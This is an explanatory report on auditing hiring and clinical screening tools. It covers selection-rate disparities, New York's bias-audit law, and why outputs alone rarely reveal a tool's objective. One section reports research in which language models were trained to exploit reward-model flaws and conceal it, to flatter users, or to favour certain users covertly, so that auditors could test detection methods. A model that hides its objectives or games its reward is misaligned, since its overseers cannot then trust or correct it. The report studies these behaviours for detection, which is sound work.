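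These bounds assume that nobody knows which of the 200 were selected, but the organisation's own records show this. If the tool selected 76 of them and rejected 124, the ratio is between 0.72 and 1.11. It is lowest if all the rejected people were Black and none of the selected people were. Letting the white rate vary as well would widen both ranges. An auditor with access to the records should therefore ask for the outcomes of the people with no recorded group, as well as their number.

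When records don't include applicants' race, some auditors infer it from surnames and addresses. This can work tolerably for large groups, but the errors are not random and may follow the same patterns as the tool's decisions. It is better to ask applicants directly and store their answers where neither the tool nor the recruiter can access them.

### Four million recommendations from one vendor

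Pymetrics gave researchers the records for the largest study of this kind. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* analyses 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Most of these employers had annual revenues of at least $5 billion.

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games, which the company used to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. It built a model for each client, using the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative examples. The client influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored at least 0.5. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applicants. The researchers treat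 these applicants as rejected, since employers with about 2,400 applications per position could not read them all.

Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. The vendor's own researchers had earlier reported a similar result from pooled data.

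The results changed when the researchers analysed each position separately. They counted adverse impact only where a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the z-test was significant.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
| Adverse impact before correction for many tests | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) |
| Adverse impact after correction | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
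| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations at the most-selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The share of applications is much higher than the share of positions because the affected positions attracted more applicants. The bottom two percentages are easy to confuse. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants, but it is the share of Black applicants' applications.

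Grouping the positions by occupation hid most of the disparities. The average ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where eight positions had enough data. For women as a whole, the researchers found adverse impact in 17 positions, but nearly 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Part of that increase may come from the method, which compares each group with the most-selected one. With eight combinations of race and sex instead of four racial groups, the highest rate is more likely to be high by chance.

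About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because each employer decided whether Pymetrics could ask for it. The researchers did not infer the missing data, and they excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They expect this led them to underestimate the total adverse impact. That is convincing for the number of people and positions affected, but less clear for the 10.6%, which could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race differ from those who did not.

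The study does not establish why only some positions had disparities. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it, and the earlier review of seven models by Northeastern researchers had confirmed that it did so. A model can pass such a check and still produce a disparity if the real applicants differ from the people in the test data. The employers' choice of 50 employees could also contribute, but separating these explanations would require the training examples for each model.

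The binary cut-off is another simplification, because some clients divided the recommended applicants into two tiers or sorted all applicants into five. An employer that interviewed only the top fifth would have had different selection rates from those in the study.

### Rejected by every employer

The same records let the researchers ask whether the models kept rejecting the same people. They call it systemic rejection when an applicant gets no recommendation from any position they applied to. Some of this would happen by chance, so they calculated a baseline. If an applicant applies to k positions with selection rates s₁ to s_k, and the positions decide independently:

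chance of rejection everywhere = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k)

If three positions independently reject 40%, 50% and 30% of applicants, all three will reject the same person 6% of the time. The researchers averaged this baseline over all applicants with the same number of applications and compared it with the observed rate. The observed rate was higher at every number of applications. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, whereas four independent positions with the average rejection rate of 41.8% would all reject the same person about 3% of the time. Of the people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, but there were only 522 people in this group.

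This is partly because Pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could count against several applications. It also used 42 of its models at more than one employer, and employers that shared a model gave an applicant the same score.

For comparison, the researchers applied the baseline to the fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to 108 companies, and it accurately predicted the rate of universal rejection. The researchers suggest that the excess may be specific to screening by a single vendor. The comparison gives only limited support for this, because Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in how well they suit a job. Someone poorly suited to banking may be rejected by four banks that use four different tools. The study has no independent measure of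 how good the applicants were, so it cannot distinguish a shared mistake from a shared correct judgement.

The researchers then asked what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They drew 1,000 applicants at random and had Pymetrics rescore them with 495 of its models. Because the company's systems had changed over the years, only 939 could be rescored. Each of them received recommendations from at least 52 models. Since applying to 495 jobs is unrealistic, the researchers also limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones they had actually applied to. Under that assumption, a person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

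Rescoring could be useful in other audits. If the auditor runs the same applicants through every customer's model, differences in selection rates can't come from differences in who applied. Suppose an auditor runs the same 1,000 people through the models a vendor built for 30 banks, and three models recommend far fewer Black applicants than the others. The auditor then knows which three configurations to examine. Rescoring requires a tool that gives the same answer each time, as the Pymetrics models did but many language models do not.

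The terms of access were unusually favourable to the researchers. Pymetrics could not edit or veto the findings. It had 30 days before publication to ask for the removal of confidential company information, and it could start fixing any problem the researchers reported and have those efforts described in the paper. But the researchers could not share the data, and their access ended in December 2025, so outsiders cannot check the calculations. The records come from game-based tests and end in 2022, before employers began using language models to screen on a large scale. The figures are weak evidence of how common disparities are in those newer tools, although the case for analysing each position separately applies equally to them.

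### What New York City requires

New York's Local Law 144 makes employers publish figures of this kind. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. Enforcement began in July 2023.

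According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the auditor must at least calculate selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The auditor may leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. The employer must publish these results with the number of people in each category, the number whose category is unknown, the source of the data and the date it began using the tool.

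The audit should use historical data from the tool's use. Employers can pool their data even if they were hiring for dissimilar jobs, so a published audit could combine the two jobs in the worked example into a single ratio of 0.92. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data instead. The city has not defined "statistically significant" or set any standard for test data, but it forbids auditors to infer applicants' race or sex.

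Comparing scores with the median, as the law requires, can understate the gap at an employer's real cut-off. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The lower-scoring group's rate of scoring above the median is 0.85 times the other group's, but its rate of reaching the top 5% of applicants is only about 0.66 times the other group's. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could comply by publishing the 0.85 figure.

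DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that New York City's law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that describes the score as one factor among several can therefore decide that it has nothing to audit. The law also excludes searches of people who have not applied for a specific job, so it probably would not cover a service like Barcelona Activa's.

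### What the published audits contain

*Null Compliance* is named for this discretion. When an employer publishes no audit, outsiders cannot tell whether it is breaking the law or has decided that the law does not apply. According to a summary by Gerchick and colleagues, the study found only 13 separate audit reports, containing 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the ACLU, searched for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Among the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, they found audits for about 2%. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list. Some employers also replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

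At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the 96% figure because a report typically contains dozens of ratios, and only one has to be low. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when the comparison is with the most-selected group. The auditors apparently disagreed about which groups to include when they looked for the highest rate.

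The data behind the ratios were often weak:

- 83% of the audits lacked race or sex for some applicants. Under the bounds described above, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the missing people were distributed like the known ones, the figure was 28%.
- 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and such scores carry no information about the tool.
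- 62% of the audits did not identify the job, so readers could not check for the kind of masking that the Pymetrics study found.
- Several employers that used HireVue tools posted results that appeared to come from the same analysis. A reader could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that had posted it.

The published audits are also unlikely to be typical, because an employer that sees a poor result has a reason to stop using the tool or to conclude that the law does not cover it. Neither choice leaves a public record, so nobody can say how much this has improved the published ratios.

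### How enforcement stands

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the city had received no complaints under the law as of September 2024. This was poor evidence of compliance, because rejected applicants seldom know that a tool screened them. People who tried to complain could also be misdirected. DLA Piper describes an audit of the city's enforcement, published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, in which the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline about hiring tools and operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place. The agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. They called the enforcement system "ineffective", and the agency agreed to most of their recommendations, including demonstrations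 of the tools where appropriate.

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote in 2025, but the agency has since become more assertive. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a data analysis division. The firm says algorithmic decision-making is among the agency's early priorities and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

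Stricter enforcement would produce more and better audits, but it would not require anyone to change a tool. The fines are for using a tool without an audit or the required notices, and can reach $1,500 per violation per day. DCWP says the law requires no particular action when an audit suggests a disparate impact, and it refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

### What an impact ratio leaves out

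An impact ratio does not depend on whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Suppose two warehouses each have 100 male and 100 female applicants for supervisor jobs, and each warehouse's tool passes 40 men and 36 women. Of the 76 people who pass at each warehouse, 57 turn out to be good supervisors at the first and 23 at the second. The impact ratio is 0.90 at both, so the two tools would look the same in an audit under Local Law 144. Even the success rates would be incomplete evidence, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

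A low ratio is also incomplete evidence. The licence filter produced a ratio of 0.67 between women and men. The requirement may be justified if supervisors drive the company's vans every day, but if they never leave the building, it excludes women for no purpose. The selection records are identical in both cases, so the auditor has to find out what the job involves. The Pymetrics researchers similarly say that their own results can justify an investigation but do not show that any employer broke the law or had a less discriminatory alternative.

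The ratio also doesn't measure whether the objective is a good one. If an employer builds a model from 50 current employees, its auditor can calculate how often people in each group resemble them closely enough to pass, without checking whether those 50 were good at their jobs. New York requires ratios for sex and race but not for age or disability, so the warehouse company could ask for a "young, fast-moving team", filter out everyone who finished school before 2005, and still publish an audit in which every ratio is above 0.8.

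## Why outputs alone do not identify the objective

An auditor who cannot see a tool's configuration can rarely work out its objective fully from paired applications, platform accounts and selection records. These show what the tool does, but several objectives can produce the same outputs on every case the auditor has seen.

### How different objectives produce the same shortlist

A call centre could rank applicants by how many months they will probably stay, or by how much money it will save on replacing them. If every extra month saves money, the two rankings are identical. Less closely related objectives can also produce the same ranking. People who stay calm with difficult customers may both sell more and stay longer, so a tool that predicts sales and a tool that predicts length of stay might rank a typical group of applicants in the same order.

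The cut-off hides most of the ranking. If a tool shortlists three people out of ten, 30,240 different rankings would give the same shortlist, because the three could be in any order and so could the seven it rejected. An auditor who also sees the scores can rule out most of these rankings.

When two goals are correlated, only unusual cases distinguish them. For sales and length of stay, examples are a brilliant salesperson who changes jobs every eight months and a loyal employee who sells very little. The bank's objective was easy to distinguish from the travel company's because all four of their applicants were unusual in this way. A real pool of applicants may contain few such people, and a set of test profiles based on typical CVs may contain none.

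### Sales or length of stay?

Suppose an insurer's call centre uses the same assessment, and its auditor knows only that the tool predicts either sales or length of stay. The two versions would make different decisions on 10% of profiles. The auditor submits profiles drawn at random. If d is the share of profiles on which the versions disagree and n is the number of profiles, then:

chance of missing every disagreement = (1 − d)ⁿ

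With 20 profiles, this is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In roughly one audit in eight, the results would fit both objectives equally well.

| Share of profiles on which the objectives disagree | Chance that 20 random profiles miss every disagreement | Profiles needed for a 95% chance of including one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

The number needed is roughly 3 divided by d. Submitting the same 20 profiles again doesn't help, since they would fall on the same side of the line each time.

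The auditor needs far fewer profiles if they are chosen deliberately. An application from someone with an excellent sales record and five jobs in six years could teach the auditor more than 20 random ones. Hartmann and colleagues similarly query the cases on which two models differ most. But the auditor must already have both objectives in mind and a fair idea of how each would treat the profile. If people who left the insurer early also sold little, even a sales model might reject this applicant.

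If the tool passes her, the auditor can rule out an objective based purely on length of stay, because a tool with that objective would have rejected her. This does not prove that the tool selects for sales. It might select applicants whose earlier job titles contain the word "sales", or applicants who resemble the insurer's current staff. If the tool is a language model that sometimes gives different answers to the same input, the auditor should repeat the test before ruling out any objective.

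The tool might also combine the two goals. Suppose it averages a sales score and a length-of-stay score, each out of 100, and the cut-off is 70. An applicant with 90 for sales and 50 for length of stay passes only if sales carry at least half the weight. If another applicant with 80 and 50 fails, sales must carry less than two-thirds. These two results narrow the range for the weight, but only if the tool averages these two scores and uses nothing else. A factorial test has the same limitation, because an auditor who finds a large weight on past sales jobs still can't tell which outcome the model learned to predict.

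### When more analysis cannot help

If two possibilities would have produced the same evidence, no analysis of that evidence can tell them apart. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) applies this standard statistical argument to approving updates to AI agents. It describes two worlds in which the evidence available before approval is the same, but the update is safe in one and harmful in the other. An auditor can approve the update, block it or abstain.

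Because the evidence is the same, the probability of each decision is the same in both worlds. Call these probabilities p for approving, q for blocking and r for abstaining. Approving is wrong in the harmful world and blocking is wrong in the safe one, so the two error rates are p and q. They add up to 1 − r, which means that at least one of them is half of that or more:

larger error rate ≥ (1 − r) ÷ 2

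An auditor who abstains 20% of the time will therefore be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the worlds. The auditor can avoid all errors only by always abstaining.

For the insurer, the tool selects for sales in one world and for length of stay in the other. The bound does not apply in full, because the test results would sometimes differ between the two worlds. If the two tools disagree on 10% of profiles, a test of 20 random profiles gives the same results in both worlds 12% of the time. An auditor who always gives an answer has to guess then, and so will be wrong at least 6% of the time in one of the worlds. If the tools disagree on only 1% of profiles, this minimum error rate rises to 41%.

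Behera and Payal also built 272 pairs of simulated cases with identical records and opposite outcomes. Each of the nine decision rules they tried gave the same answers for both members of every pair, as the argument requires. They then collected new data on how often the updates harmed each group of users. With 20,000 attempted observations, their monitoring method met their standard for correct decisions in all 272 pairs. In a separate test, it often reached no decision when the affected group was rare, the effect was small or half the outcomes were missing. They designed the pairs to be indistinguishable, so the study does not show how often auditors face this problem in practice. It does suggest that auditors who face it should look for a new kind of evidence. For example, the insurer's auditor might ask for the database query that defines the target variable instead of submitting another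 batch of typical profiles.

### What theory says about inferring goals

Machine learning researchers have studied a more general version of the problem. A reward function assigns a number to each thing a system might do, and the system acts to maximise the total. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions would still be possible if an observer had unlimited data of a given kind, and in most cases there are many. They call a reward function partially identifiable when the data rule out some candidates but leave more than one.

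If a system compares options without error, its choices show how it ranks them, but not how much more it values one than another. Noisy comparisons can show this too if the system makes more mistakes when two options are close in value, because the frequency of its mistakes then indicates how close they are. An auditor could use this with a language model that compares applicants in pairs. If the model picks Ana over Ben in 55 of 100 runs and Ana over Dev in 95, it probably rates Ben much closer to Ana than it rates Dev. But the inference needs a correct model of the noise, and Skalse and colleagues caution that their own result relies heavily on the form of noise they assumed.

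Uncertainty about the reward function is harmless if all the remaining possibilities lead to the same outcome. For instance, a regulator who wants to know which of this year's applicants will pass an insurer's screening tool doesn't need to know whether the tool predicts sales or length of stay, provided the same applicants would pass under either objective.

The difference starts to matter when conditions change. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function inferred in one environment can be almost unconstrained in another, even if the two differ only in how actions lead to results. Their proof concerns sequences of decisions and assumes that the reward depends on what happens next. It therefore does not apply directly to a tool that makes one decision per applicant, but the practical risk is similar. Suppose the insurer opens a weekend shift that attracts students, who sell well and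 leave within months. The two objectives might now disagree on 40% of applicants instead of 10%, and the auditor could not predict from tests on the old applicants which of that 40% the tool will pass.

Combining different kinds of data narrows the set of possible objectives when each kind rules out some that the others can't. Skalse and colleagues note that most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities, and suggest using data from several environments. An auditor therefore has reason to test the tool on a second vacancy where good salespeople tend to leave early, since more tests on the original vacancy may add little.

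Auditors can also report a range of objectives instead of a single best guess. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, did this for a language model they had trained to produce less toxic text. They paired its outputs with the original model's and assumed the objective was a weighted sum of text features. They started with a wide range of possible weights and, after each batch of pairs, gave more probability to weights that favoured the trained model's text. The range narrowed as they added batches. Training the original model on the average of the remaining weights reduced its toxicity about as much as training it on the true objective had.

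Reporting a range is more honest than giving a single answer, but a narrow range can still be wrong, because the weights would probably converge even if the true objective were not a weighted sum of those features. Bou and colleagues could also compare the model with its earlier version, which an auditor of a hiring tool would seldom have.

### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find an objective planted in a language model. They trained the model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and not to reveal this. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model with different levels of access. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025)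 reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without the data failed.

With so few teams, it is hard to separate the effect of access from differences in skill or luck. The result is still suggestive for screening tools, where the equivalent data would be the past hiring decisions or model employees that the organisation supplied.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the exercise many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent questioned a model, then submitted ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that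 examined the model's internal workings did less well. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so current models would probably score higher.

Sheshadri and colleagues observe that the agent found it easier to check a hypothesis than to think of the right one. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent read summaries that described this but mistook it for flattery. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this until it had a tool that made the model write the user's messages, in some of which the user claimed to work at Anthropic. A hiring tool that favoured applicants from one recruitment agency would be similarly hard to detect, because it would look normal until somebody submitted an application that named the agency.

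The experiment closest to screening is *Pando* (2026), by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the fields. An AI auditor saw ten random cases with the model's decisions, wrote down the rule it inferred, and used it to predict the decisions on 90 other cases. The table shows the results for models that were not trained to explain their decisions.

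| Fields in the hidden rule | Accuracy from ten cases alone | Accuracy with the best internal measurements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94% | 97% |
| 2 | 84% | 90% |
| 3 | 65% | 71% |
| 4 | 57% | 61% |

The decisions were split fairly evenly between yes and no, so 57% is only slightly better than guessing. This is partly because a four-field rule in this experiment had 16 branches, so ten cases leave at least six of them untested. Accuracy improved with more cases, and an auditor who could choose the cases would probably do even better. But real tools often use far more than four fields.

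Zhong and colleagues also trained some models to explain their decisions. Using the explanations raised average accuracy from 73% to 82% when they were true, but lowered it slightly, from 75% to 73%, when they were false and cited irrelevant fields. An explanation is therefore useful to an auditor who can check it independently.

Success rates in these experiments also depend on how the researchers planted the objective. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51% for the easiest type of training and 22% for the hardest. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used a different method to retrain 80 of the *Pando* models to follow the same rules, which largely repaired the damage the original training had done to the models' general abilities. Where general ability improved most, one technique for reading a model's internal state also became better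 at recovering the rule. They then planted biases in medical models, such as diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, and again found that an auditor's success varied with how much the training had damaged the model. No success rate from these studies should be read as the chance of finding a real employer's objective, because employers do not usually train a tool to hide what it selects for and do not limit themselves to one clearly defined behaviour.

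### Questions that outputs can answer

Auditors can answer many questions without knowing the objective. Zhang and Kuhn did not know what the Chinese job boards were trying to maximise, but their paired accounts provided good evidence that the boards used declared gender. An auditor can likewise test whether a tool's outputs comply with a stated rule.

Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, set out a general test for rules of the form "the algorithm should behave similarly for these two inputs". The auditor submits both inputs, collects m items of output for each, and checks whether the two sets could plausibly have come from the same source. Suppose a regulator requires a job board to show similarly paid jobs to users who differ only in age. If pay follows a bell curve with a known spread, the board fails when:

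(difference in average pay)² ÷ variance of pay ≥ 2 × 3.84 ÷ m

The 3.84 is the same 5% threshold as in McNemar's test. With 100 ads per user and a standard deviation of €8,000, the board fails if the averages differ by more than about €2,200. Cen and Shah leave the platform's objective unspecified, so the test works equally well whether the board is maximising clicks or advertising fees. The threshold limits false accusations to about 5%, but the test can still miss violations. With only ten ads per user, a gap of €6,000 would pass.

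An auditor can also measure a gap between groups without reconstructing the model. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) estimated such gaps accurately while several models still fitted all the answers. They consider this an advantage because a vendor can allow the audit without giving away its product. If the owner alters answers to conceal a gap, their method can cope only if the chance of tampering with any one comparison stays below a half.

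If the owner makes a specific claim, such as "98% of our summaries are accurate", an auditor may need to check only a small part of the evidence. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a protocol in which the owner runs most of the evaluations and the auditor verifies the claim with far fewer.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence of how much an auditor can learn from outputs. Liu and Yang trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made 24 copies with one flaw each. In a blinded test, GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 through queries alone. The flaws were substantial: some models underestimated the risk for a subgroup, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point. The auditor found the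 flaw in 69 of 72 runs and nearly always listed it first.

The language model also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance, mostly because the effect was real but small. About 15% described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. A script written specifically for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. The language model's instructions listed the kinds of problem to look for, so the study does not show how well it would find a flaw that nobody had described.

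The instructions also stated which outcome each model predicted, either death or "death or dependency". The auditor therefore already knew the target variable, which is often what the auditor of a screening tool is trying to discover. It then wrote formulas, typically with 128 terms, that explained on average 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. A formula like that would let an auditor predict a screening tool's decisions, but the auditor might still not know whether the developers had trained the tool on sales, length of stay or a manager's ratings.

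### Objective, intention and effect

People who disagree about what a tool is "really" selecting for often mix up three things that can each change without the others. The intention is what the people who set up the tool wanted to achieve. The objective is what their settings make it select for, and the effect is who gets through.

An experiment in *Computation, not weight access* (2026), also by Liu and Yang, illustrates the difference. They trained a small model on simulated patients to predict death within a month of a brain haemorrhage. In the training data, they lowered the recorded risk of death for women farmers over 65, to imitate a place where families take dying patients home and nobody records the deaths. The model learned to give these women lower risk scores. A hospital could use such a model to decide which patients a specialist sees first.

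| | In this example | Where to find evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intention | Help the patients most likely to die | Interviews, minutes, procurement papers |
| Objective | Select patients likely to have a recorded death within a month | Target variable and training data |
| Effect | Older women farmers wait longer than equally ill patients | Outputs, selection records and later outcomes |

GPT-6 Astra found the affected group in all six runs in which it could do calculations, and queries worked as well as access to the model's weights. But an auditor can't tell from the low scores alone what caused them, because they would look the same if these women really had a lower risk of death. To find out, the hospital would need to check the recorded deaths against another source, such as a burial register.

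A harmful effect is weak evidence of a harmful intention, and finding no effect does not rule out such an intention. A manager who wants to avoid older applicants might add "digital natives preferred" to a prompt, but the instruction might not affect the language model's output. Tests with paired applications would then show no effect of age, even though the manager intended to discriminate. The instruction would also remain in the configuration, where a model update could make it take effect.

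Even a tool's settings may not show what the organisation intended. Each of SABRE's sorting criteria looked reasonable, and only the testimony of American Airlines' president established their purpose.

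## Testing the tool against a stated goal

An auditor who knows what an organisation wanted from a tool can check whether the tool selects the cases that serve that goal, without having to infer the objective from outputs. For example, a hospital might say that its extra-care programme is for the patients who need the most help. An auditor can also propose a goal as a hypothesis, such as "this tool selects people who will stay". Either way, the test needs a measure of the goal that does not come from the tool.

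### Comparing groups at the same score

Developers call the recorded values of a target variable labels. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, use the term "label choice bias" for the harm that follows when a tool predicts a biased stand-in for what the organisation cares about. Their guide for health-care organisations describes how to test for it. The procedure has four steps:

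1. Name the ideal outcome. The auditor asks which decision the tool informs and what the people making it would most like to know. For an extra-care programme, that is how much care each patient will need.
2. Name what the tool predicts. Staff may not know this. In the playbook's example, a team leader calls the tool a "risk engine" and says that it predicts risk. The auditor learns from the developer's promotional material that it predicts health-care costs over the next year.
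3. Compare groups on the ideal outcome at equal scores. The auditor sorts cases into bands by score and plots the average ideal outcome in each band, with a separate line for each group. If the lines lie apart, people with the same score have different needs.
4. Re-rank the same cases under another target. The auditor trains a second model to predict something closer to the ideal outcome, selects the same number of cases with it, and sees who enters and who drops out.

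With H for the ideal outcome and R for the score, a tool passes the third step if, at every score r:

average H among group A with R = r is equal to average H among group B with R = r

Developers often run the same comparison on the target variable. A tool can pass that check and still fail the test against the stated goal, because it may predict the wrong thing equally well for everybody. No automated check can detect a wrong target until a person has named the right one. The playbook lists several mismatches between target and goal in health care.

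| Use of the tool | Ideal outcome | What the tool relies on | Why they differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency triage | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient will probably use | Equally urgent patients use different amounts, depending on race and insurance |
| Clinic scheduling | Choosing not to attend | Any missed appointment | Some people miss appointments because they have trouble getting there |
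| Preventive care | A new disease | A diagnosis code on an insurance claim | Coding varies with the doctor, the hospital's billing and the insurance |
| Discharge from hospital | Inability to live at home without help | Physical mobility | Poor mobility has a larger impact on people with little money |

The timing of the measurements also matters. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ground(less) Truth* that a decision can change both the outcome people care about and the recorded proxy for it. Enrolling a patient in a treatment programme may raise her costs and improve her health. If the auditor measures health after the programme has helped the patients with high scores, those patients will look less needy than they were when the tool selected them.

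### Cost as a stand-in for health

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known use of this test. They studied a commercial tool that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for an extra-care programme. The tool automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

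The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The tool did not use race. It used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict their total medical spending in the next year.

| At the same score | Black patients | White patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Actual cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
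| Actual cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The tool did what its developers had trained it to do, since patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But among patients with the same score, Black patients were sicker, with higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

The two comparisons differ because hospitals and insurers spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. Their data do not show how much each contributed.

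They then estimated how many patients this affected. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients just above a cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, stopping when the next pair to be swapped were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of the patients selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% comes from a simulation, not a real model, though people often quote it as the result of fixing the tool. The simulation used how ill patients turned out to be, which no tool can know in advance. It also replaced white patients only with Black patients, so it never brought in a very sick white patient from below the cut-off. Ranking everyone by health would therefore probably give a lower figure.

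The fourth step gives a more practical estimate. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kind of data, each with a different target variable, and examined the patients each model ranked in the top 3%.

| Target variable | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
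| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected under the illness target accounted for a somewhat smaller share of spending and a larger share of illness.

Doctors did little to correct the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each score band would have given 26.9%.

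The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

### The records behind the finding

Obermeyer and colleagues had the tool's scores, the insurance claims used to produce them, and the same patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and later costs. They also knew the tool's target variable. They contacted the manufacturer only after they had finished, so an auditor with a hospital's cooperation could do much the same.

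An auditor who compared the scores of paired patients differing only in race would have missed the problem. The tool did not use race, so two patients with identical claims received identical scores. But the claims did not fully capture illness, and Black patients were, on average, sicker than white patients with similar bills. An auditor can discover this bias only by measuring illness separately.

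Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the tool selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients. An auditor looking only at this impact ratio might have wrongly concluded that the tool favoured Black patients.

The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure too, since a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap would be larger than the measured one. This is one reason to repeat the comparison with several measures, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with blood tests and blood pressure. The developers of the Allegheny tool similarly checked its scores against hospital records of injuries.

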